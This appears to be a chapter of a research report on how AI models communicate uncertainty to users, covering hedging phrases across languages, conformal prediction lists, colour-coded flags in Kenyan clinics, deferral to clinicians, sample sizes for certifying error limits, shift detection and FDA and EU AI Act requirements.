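Chatbots usually express doubt in words, if they express it at all. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 122 people to read explanations from three language models and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance, but the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The text therefore left out most of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were wrong.

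Another 179 people read answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People trusted the answers more when the phrase expressed more confidence. Longer explanations also raised trust, but they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge may therefore have less effect at the start of a long, fluent reply.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. People judged the model's reliability better with these responses, but their own answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice tests, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one, so a hedge is most useful when the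 reader can look up the answer or ask someone.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that users relied heavily on language models' answers whether the models stated their confidence or only implied it by answering without a hedge. It traced the models' overconfidence to training on human ratings, because the raters were biased against uncertain wording.

The effect of a phrase also depends on the language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. The team separately measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it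 used strong wording.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded replies | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two. It is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different questions and GPT-4o is now an old model.

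Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but that the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply when it was in Japanese. Hedges are common in ordinary Japanese, so readers probably take them less seriously as warnings. Developers therefore can't assume that a translated English hedge will have the same effect. The study covered only languages with plenty of training text, so reliance could differ in languages such as Swahili or Hindi.

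### Short lists of possible answers

With a list such as "blight or rust", a farmer knows which diseases to compare. Conformal prediction, described in the previous section, produces lists that get longer when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared conformal lists with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal lists in all three tasks. The conformal lists were shorter on average, and their length gave a clue to how difficult each case was.

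*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a more mixed result from 600 people who labelled everyday photographs. Some had no help, and others saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal list. People did worse with conformal lists than with the top ten on familiar photographs, but better on photographs the team had distorted with effects such as blur, snow and frost. This may be because the probabilities were well calibrated on the familiar photographs but not on the distorted ones. The result is encouraging for use at new sites, although artificial distortions may not represent the changes caused by a new camera or crop variety.

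The lists can become too long for a farmer to compare every disease on them. Even on familiar photographs, where 56% of the lists had at most one label, about 5% had more than 60.

The best way to use a short list is also not well defined, unlike the best way to use a calibrated probability, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. A farmer who is told there is a 70% chance of blight can weigh the cost of spraying against the likely loss. "Blight or rust" doesn't show which is more likely, so the farmer might treat the more dangerous disease, pay for a test or go with a hunch.

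### Coloured flags in Kenyan clinics

The largest studies of flags concern AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. As a clinician fills in a patient's electronic record, a language model checks the notes and returns a colour. Green means it found no concerns, yellow adds a bell the clinician can choose to open, and red opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

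The colours flag problems in the clinician's notes, such as a missing vital sign or an unnecessary antibiotic. They do not indicate the model's confidence in its assessment. The model can raise a red flag with high confidence and be wrong, or show green when it has missed a problem. AI Consult therefore shows how clinicians respond to flags, but not whether a model can signal its own uncertainty.

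Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics where about half the clinicians had an AI decision-support tool. Physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a month of adjustment, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which supplies the tool's model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

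Clinicians often ignored the flags at first. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red flag unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the tool ran in the background without showing its warnings. Penda then coached clinicians and told them how their rates compared with those of colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red flag fell to 20% in the group that saw the warnings and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The benefit seems to have depended on training and follow-up as well as on the flags.

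In Penda's early tests, incomplete patient histories set off so many red flags that the team relaxed the standard. The team added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen had been waiting in case a warning was still coming.

A green tick could easily give false reassurance. The reviewing physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red flag for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 20.5% of those that ended with green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

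Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later randomised trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians, 52 of whom had the tool. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when the clinician had the tool. These ratings may overstate the improvement in care, since clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes.

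The trial found no significant change in treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses within 14 days. The rate was 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. One of them estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

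The trial also examined what clinicians did after 1,000 red alerts. The reviewing physicians rated the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of these cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinicians' decisions about following the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. The compulsory warning therefore made clinicians look, but they often did not go on to do what the reviewers thought right.

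Yellow flags can matter too, although clinicians can skip them. Vyonne Njeri, a clinician at Penda, told NPR about a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow flag prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a sign of a defect that a specialist later confirmed. She finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time.

### Requests for a better photo or more facts

When a model is unsure, it can request the information it lacks, which gives the user a specific task. As described earlier, retaking blurred eye photographs while patients were still in the clinic made most of them usable. Farming chatbots use the same approach when they ask which crop is affected, as do triage chatbots that make their advice depend on a glucose reading.

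This works only if the person can supply what the system asks for. Penda had to stop AI Consult from requesting tests its clinics did not offer and patient history its clinicians did not routinely collect. A developer who moves such a tool to a new region would have to check its requests again, since a clinic without the equipment can only ignore them.

### Silence with referral

When a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, withholding doubtful answers means losing many right ones. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding over half of its right answers. For every 1,000 answers, users would lose more than 375 right ones to avoid about 230 wrong ones. If the model hedged instead, users would see all of the answers but might act on the wrong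 ones.

Calculations about deferral usually assume that the person who receives a deferred case decides as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The cases came from real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, and the possible causes included pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician worked on three cases without AI and six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced predictions likely to do harm with the message "the model **defers** to you".

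When the model was wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on their own and 50% when they saw its prediction. Hiding the wrong predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then failed to give a needed treatment significantly more often than without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment in these patients.

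Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a hint that the disease was absent. Instructions did not prevent the problem, even though every clinician in this group had first confirmed that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". A real system might do worse because it would leave some wrong predictions on the screen, whereas this one used the patients' known diagnoses to hide them all.

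### People who cannot read the warning

None of these experiments included people with low literacy or people who use a service only by voice. The participants were clinicians, other medical experts or people who could read and answer questions online. Yet some of the farm-advice pilots in Kenya and Bihar reach farmers through ordinary phone calls.

A farmer on the phone cannot see a red box or look back over a list of five diseases, and a spoken percentage is easy to forget. A single question, such as which leaves turned yellow first, may suit a call better because the farmer can answer it immediately. A test of this would need to check whether farmers understood the question and what they did after the call.

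## How can the warning signals be tested before release?

Developers usually test a model on a random share of their data, perhaps a fifth, and train it on the rest. If the data come from five hospitals, all five appear in both parts, along with the same scanners, the same labelling habits and often the same patients. The test then measures how well the warnings work at those five hospitals, but not how well they would work at a new one.

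A random split also mixes early and late records. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of models that predicted hospital deaths using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models stayed useful for over a year and then gradually got worse. Ten-fold cross-validation, which repeats the random split ten times, was of limited use for predicting this decline.

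### A test in seven steps

Suppose a developer wants to take an eye-screening model from city hospitals to rural clinics. A stricter test could go as follows:

1. Write down the intended conditions: the patients, cameras, languages and staff, and the highest acceptable error rate among answered cases. This catches gaps in the data, such as the missing ungradable photographs in the early Thai comparison of Google's eye model. A random split has the same gaps as the data it divides. The answers should also take the form that users will see, since answer format changed the triage results for chatbots.
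2. List the likely shifts and the right response to each. The model should probably still answer when the camera is new, but it should abstain on a disease that it has no label for. This catches tests that are too easy, such as using cars and flowers to represent unfamiliar leaves. A random split contains almost no unfamiliar cases of any kind.
3. Hold out whole sites, devices and languages. The developer trains on four hospitals, tests on the fifth, and repeats this for each hospital. This catches models that rely on local cues, which a random split leaves in both parts. Paul tested rice-leaf classifiers in this way, with whole collections held out.
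4. Fix the confidence cut-off using only the training sites. Applying it unchanged to the held-out site shows whether errors or deferrals rise there. With a random split, the cut-off comes from the same conditions as the test, so it looks more reliable than it is.
5. Collect labelled cases from the target site. The rural clinics may differ from every city hospital, and only local labels can reveal a conditional shift. The sample should be random, so that it includes cases that the model answers confidently.
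6. Run the model silently beside normal practice. It processes every new case, but staff do not see its output. This catches slow uploads, missing records and more deferrals than the staff can handle, none of which occur in a stored dataset.
7. Decide, using the limits from the first step. The developer might release the model everywhere, only for the groups that passed, or not at all. Setting the limits in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result for one group because the average looks good.

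If each hospital uses a different type of camera, leaving out a hospital in the third step also leaves out its camera, so the test cannot show whether the hospital or the camera caused a failure. Developers also often retrain the model on data from all the sites before release, so the released model differs slightly from the one they tested. The fifth and sixth steps should use the retrained model.

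A silent run can take a while. If a clinic sees 40 patients a day and the model answers for 60% of them, the clinic would collect 24 answered cases a day and need about eight working days to reach 179. If one in 50 of the answered patients has a rare complication, finding 29 of them would take about 60 working days. Staff also have to make their diagnoses without seeing the model's answers, or some of its mistakes will carry over into the labels. A silent run cannot show how people react to a warning, so a developer still needs a supervised trial with the warnings switched on.

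### How many labelled cases are enough?

Suppose the limit is a 10% error rate among answered cases, and the developer accepts a 5% risk of passing a model that exceeds it. If the true error rate were exactly 10%, the chance of 28 right answers in a row would be 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, and the chance of 29 would be 4.7%. So 29 answered cases with no mistakes are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%.

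The exact binomial test extends this to samples with some mistakes. With E mistakes in n answered cases, a limit α and an accepted risk δ, the model passes if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{E}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^{i}(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\le\delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing so few mistakes if the true error rate were at the limit.

Testing several groups together gives a bad model more chances to pass by luck. With six groups, such as three languages on two kinds of phone, the simplest correction is to divide the 5% risk by six, which leaves 0.83% for each group. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has a 0.87% chance (0.9⁴⁵) of answering 45 cases without a mistake and a 0.79% chance (0.9⁴⁶) of answering 46. Each group therefore needs 46 answered cases with no mistakes, or 276 in all.

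These minimums are too strict for many good models. One with a true error rate of 5%, half the limit, would get 29 answers right in a row only 23% of the time. A larger sample leaves room for some mistakes:

| Answered cases | Most mistakes allowed | Chance that a model with 5% error passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% |
| 179 | 11 | 81% |

With six groups of 46 cases each, the same model would have less than a one in a million chance of passing in all six. A developer who plans for the minimum will therefore usually fail, and may be tempted to try again. But a model with a 10% error rate would have about a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh samples of 29.

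The numbers in the table include only answered cases. At a 90% cut-off, gpt-6-luna answered 59% of English requests and 27% of Javanese ones, so reaching 179 answers would take about 300 labelled requests in English and 660 in Javanese. The groups with the worst coverage therefore need the most labelled requests. The number of answers also varies by chance. Calculations in *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) imply that if a model answers half of all cases, labelling 58 gives only a 55% chance of getting the 29 answers needed.

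The cases must also be independent. Ten photographs each of three patients do not count as 30 cases, because the model is likely to repeat the same mistake in all ten photographs of a patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), that ignoring repeated measurements can make the uncertainty look too small. Smaller samples can support a weaker guarantee that holds only on average, as when the six eye photographs were used to restore a limit on missed blood vessels.

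### Certifying many groups

Priye and colleagues studied systems that must pass the exact test separately in each group, such as each disease or type of request. The system answers in the groups that pass and abstains in the others. The table gives the number of answered cases each group needs for an 80% chance of passing, with a true error rate of 5%, a limit of 10% and a total risk of 5%:

| Groups | Answered cases in each | Total |
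|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

As groups are added, the number of answered cases needed in each group grows slowly, but the total grows quickly. The gap between the model's true error rate and the limit matters even more. With 50 groups and a true error rate of 9%, each group needs 13,407 answered cases, about 30 times as many as at 5%. The required sample grows roughly with 1/(α − r)², where α is the limit and r is the true error rate, so reducing the gap from five percentage points to one multiplies the sample by about 25, slightly less than the exact calculation gives.

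Making the cut-off stricter can greatly reduce the number of labelled cases needed. If a stricter cut-off lowered the error rate from 9% to 5% and coverage from 80% to 50%, each of the 50 groups would need about 900 labelled cases instead of nearly 17,000.

The developer can also test several cut-offs without raising the risk of accepting an unsafe one, if they fix the order in advance. Priye and colleagues start with a strict cut-off, lower it one step at a time and stop at the first failure. The developer can accept an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one they reach wrongly passes its test, and the chance of that is no higher than for a single test.

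Merging groups is another way to reduce the number of labels needed. Priye and colleagues tested this on requests to a digital assistant from 18 everyday scenarios. Merging only groups from the same scenario lowered coverage by 17 to 25 percentage points compared with merging freely, so much of the benefit came from combining unrelated requests. If a health service merged Hindi and Punjabi, the combined group could pass even though the error rate in Punjabi was above the limit. Groups that matter for safety or fairness should stay separate, even if some then have too few cases to pass.

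Choosing the groups carefully also brought little gain over choosing them at random. In simulations, the team's method raised coverage by an average of 2 percentage points over random groupings, with a median gain of zero. The gain over a simple division into groups of similar size was larger, at 6 points. Almost no gain was possible when the confidence score was poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

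Error limits can reduce the share of images a classifier answers. One skin-lesion classifier was right on 86% of images. With errors limited to 20%, it could answer every image if all lesion types counted as one group, but only 72% if each of the seven types had to meet the limit separately. With errors limited to 10%, those shares fell to 52% and 46%. These figures come from one trained model, so another classifier with the same accuracy could do better or worse.

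### What happens if conditions change after the test?

Passing the test is evidence only about conditions similar to the sample's. Priye and colleagues changed the conditions in two ways for a classifier of assistant requests that had a 10% error limit. They first raised the share of requests that fitted none of its labels to 30% (a prevalence shift). Separately, they turned some of its confident right answers into wrong ones without changing the inputs (a conditional shift).

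| Change | Response | Error rate among answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no label | Keep the old cut-offs | 24.7% | – |
| 30% of requests fit no label | Reweight, with the new share known | 6.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests fit no label | Reweight, with the new share estimated | 13.3% | 68.7% |
| Conditional shift, 5% severity | Collect new labels and test again | 8.7% | 51.7% |
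| Conditional shift, 10% severity | Collect new labels and test again | – | 0% |

Reweighting corrected the prevalence shift when the team knew the new share of unanswerable requests, though the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. When the team had to estimate the share, the error rate stayed above the limit. A clinic would normally have to estimate how common each disease is, and might need local labels to do so.

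Reweighting could not correct the conditional shift, because the inputs had not changed. New labels worked at 5% severity, but at 10% no cut-off passed, so the system abstained on every input. This is safe, but it leaves the service without a usable model.

Monitoring a model after release was a poor substitute for testing it beforehand. A monitor built by Priye and colleagues checked two signals and had labels for 5% of requests. Within 2,000 checks, it caught only 11.3% of conditional shifts with a severity of 2.5%. Larger shifts should be easier to catch, but users would still receive wrong answers until the monitor had enough evidence.

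### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are expensive, so developers sometimes estimate a model's accuracy at a new site from unlabelled cases. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, which equals its accuracy if the model is well calibrated. But developers can't safely assume good calibration at a new site, as the satellite study by Kolluru and colleagues showed.

Average thresholded confidence estimates a model's accuracy at a new site from unlabelled cases, and it doesn't need calibrated scores. The developer first chooses a confidence cut-off using labelled cases from the original site, so that the share of cases scoring above it equals the model's accuracy there. If the model is right on 85 of 100 cases, 85 of the 100 should score above the cut-off. The estimated accuracy at the new site is the share of its cases that score above the same cut-off. If 70 of 100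 do, the estimate is 70%.

This method works if mistakes at the new site come with lower confidence, as they did at the original one, but fails if the model is confidently wrong more often. In the earlier example of a model reading 100 scans at each of two hospitals, both hospitals had the same number of scans at each confidence level. The method would therefore estimate an accuracy of about 85% at both, but the model was right on only 77 scans at the new hospital.

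Another approach is to compare the answers of two models. If each case has one right answer, at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 30% of unlabelled cases, their average error rate on those cases is at least 15%, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The disagreement rate doesn't give an upper limit on their errors, because both models can give the same wrong answer.

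Agreement can also give an estimate of accuracy, but only under a stronger assumption. Suppose a share p_k of many separately trained networks choose answer k for an input. The chance that two randomly chosen networks agree is

$$P(\text{agree}) = \sum_k p_k^2$$

Two randomly chosen networks agree with probability Σp_k², where p_k is the share of networks that choose answer k. If these shares are calibrated, answer k is right with probability p_k, so a randomly chosen network is also right with probability Σp_k², and agreement equals accuracy. For example, if 60% of the networks choose blight and 40% choose rust, two of them agree 52% of the time. If 60% of such leaves have blight and the rest have rust, a random network is also right 52% of the time. But if the networks split the same way on leaves from a healthy variety with natural mottling, they still agree 52% of the time and every answer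 is wrong.

The work of Han and colleagues on conditional shift implies that no refinement can fully solve this. The methods are still useful for ruling out a model before paying for labels, since a low estimate is a good reason to stop. A high estimate does not justify skipping the labels.

### When a hospital has labelled only some patients

Even the original hospital may not know how accurate its model is. If the model predicts a heart problem, the hospital learns the truth only for patients whose doctors ordered the relevant blood test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates a model's error at a new hospital from the original hospital's partly labelled records and the new hospital's unlabelled ones.

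Let x be a patient's recorded details and L the model's error on that patient. D is 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the chance that such a patient gets tested. Then

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\cdot\frac{D}{\pi(x)}\cdot L\right]$$

The first fraction is the weight for a new site described earlier. The second gives more weight to patients who rarely get tested.

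Suppose the old hospital has 800 younger and 200 older patients, and its doctors test 400 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones. The model is wrong on 40 of the younger tested patients (10%) and six of the older ones (30%). At the new hospital, 60% of patients are older, so the model's error rate there would be 22%. The possible estimates are:

| Correction | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
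| None | 11.0% |
| For the age of the new hospital's patients | 14.6% |
| For who gets tested | 14.0% |
| For both | 22.0% |

Only the full correction gives the right answer, but 60% of its weight comes from the 20 older patients who had the test, so one more mistake among them would raise the estimate by three percentage points.

To make the estimate more stable, Ulichney and Coston also train a model to predict the error from patients' details. They average its predictions over everyone at the new hospital, then use the weighted labelled cases to correct those predictions. The remaining bias depends on the errors in the weights multiplied by the errors in the predictions, so it is small if both are fairly accurate.

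They tested the method on American intensive-care records, using one hospital as the source and three with different patient populations as targets. In the first experiment, they used real patient details but simulated the outcomes and the decisions to test, so they knew the right answer. Their method had the least bias at all three target hospitals. Its typical error was among the lowest, but a simpler method did about as well at two hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain to show which method was best.

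The second experiment used real laboratory results, such as blood markers of heart problems. For one of these, correcting only for who got tested gave a clearly lower error estimate than the full method at two of the three hospitals. The choice of correction can therefore matter, but we can't tell which estimate was right because the untested patients have no labels.

The method assumes that who gets tested depends only on information in the hospital's records. If doctors order tests partly because a patient looks unwell, and nobody records this, the estimate is biased. It is also biased under a conditional shift. No data from the two hospitals could show whether either problem exists.

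Ulichney and Coston estimated error over all patients, but developers could adapt the method to a model that abstains. They would count an error only when the model answers wrongly, estimate the average error across all patients at the new hospital, and divide it by the model's coverage there, which can be measured without labels.

### What do regulators require?

As of December 2026, the FDA's main guidance on testing AI in medical devices is still a draft. The agency issued it in January 2025 and has made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even once final, its recommendations will not be binding, and manufacturers can use other approaches that satisfy the law.

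The FDA's draft recommends that manufacturers fix their analysis plan in advance, test on independent data, report results for subgroups, and check how well the model copes with foreseeable changes in its inputs. The FDA also considers it important to have information on how uncertain a device's outputs are. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) points out that the test data should come from different sites than the training data, so manufacturers can't rely on a random split.

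The FDA's advice on quality filters comes closest to a test of abstention. It describes two hypothetical phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease. One app looks more accurate because it rejects more photographs as poor, but some of those photographs may be good pictures of difficult cases. The FDA advises manufacturers to report the share of images rejected and to recalculate accuracy as if the model had got all of them wrong. If an app rejects 200 of 1,000 photographs and is right on 760 of the other 800, its accuracy is 95% on the photographs it accepts and 76% in the worst case.

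This check guards against rejecting too much, and would have revealed a problem like the high rejection rate in the Thai clinics. But it does not test whether a model abstains when it should, so a model that never abstains would pass easily.

FDA's separate final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans for changing a device's AI after release. A manufacturer that expects to adjust its cut-off at each new hospital might describe the procedure in such a plan.

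The rules for chatbots are less developed. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which writes text or creates images. The agency says its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. One idea, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, is a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Such an assessment could include cases where the right response is to defer. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

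The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk systems, but these do not apply yet. Articles 13 and 15 require an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, though the Act sets no maximum error rate. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.

Lawmakers postponed these duties in 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its authors updated in October 2026, the current dates are:

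| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A crop-diagnosis app would normally fall outside both groups. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes mainly bought time.

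Neither the FDA's recommendations nor the duties in the AI Act appear to require proof that a model abstains when conditions change. A provider in Europe could warn in the instructions that accuracy falls with an unfamiliar camera and still sell a model that answers confidently when used with one. The unfinished standards could close this gap, because a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the Act's corresponding requirements.
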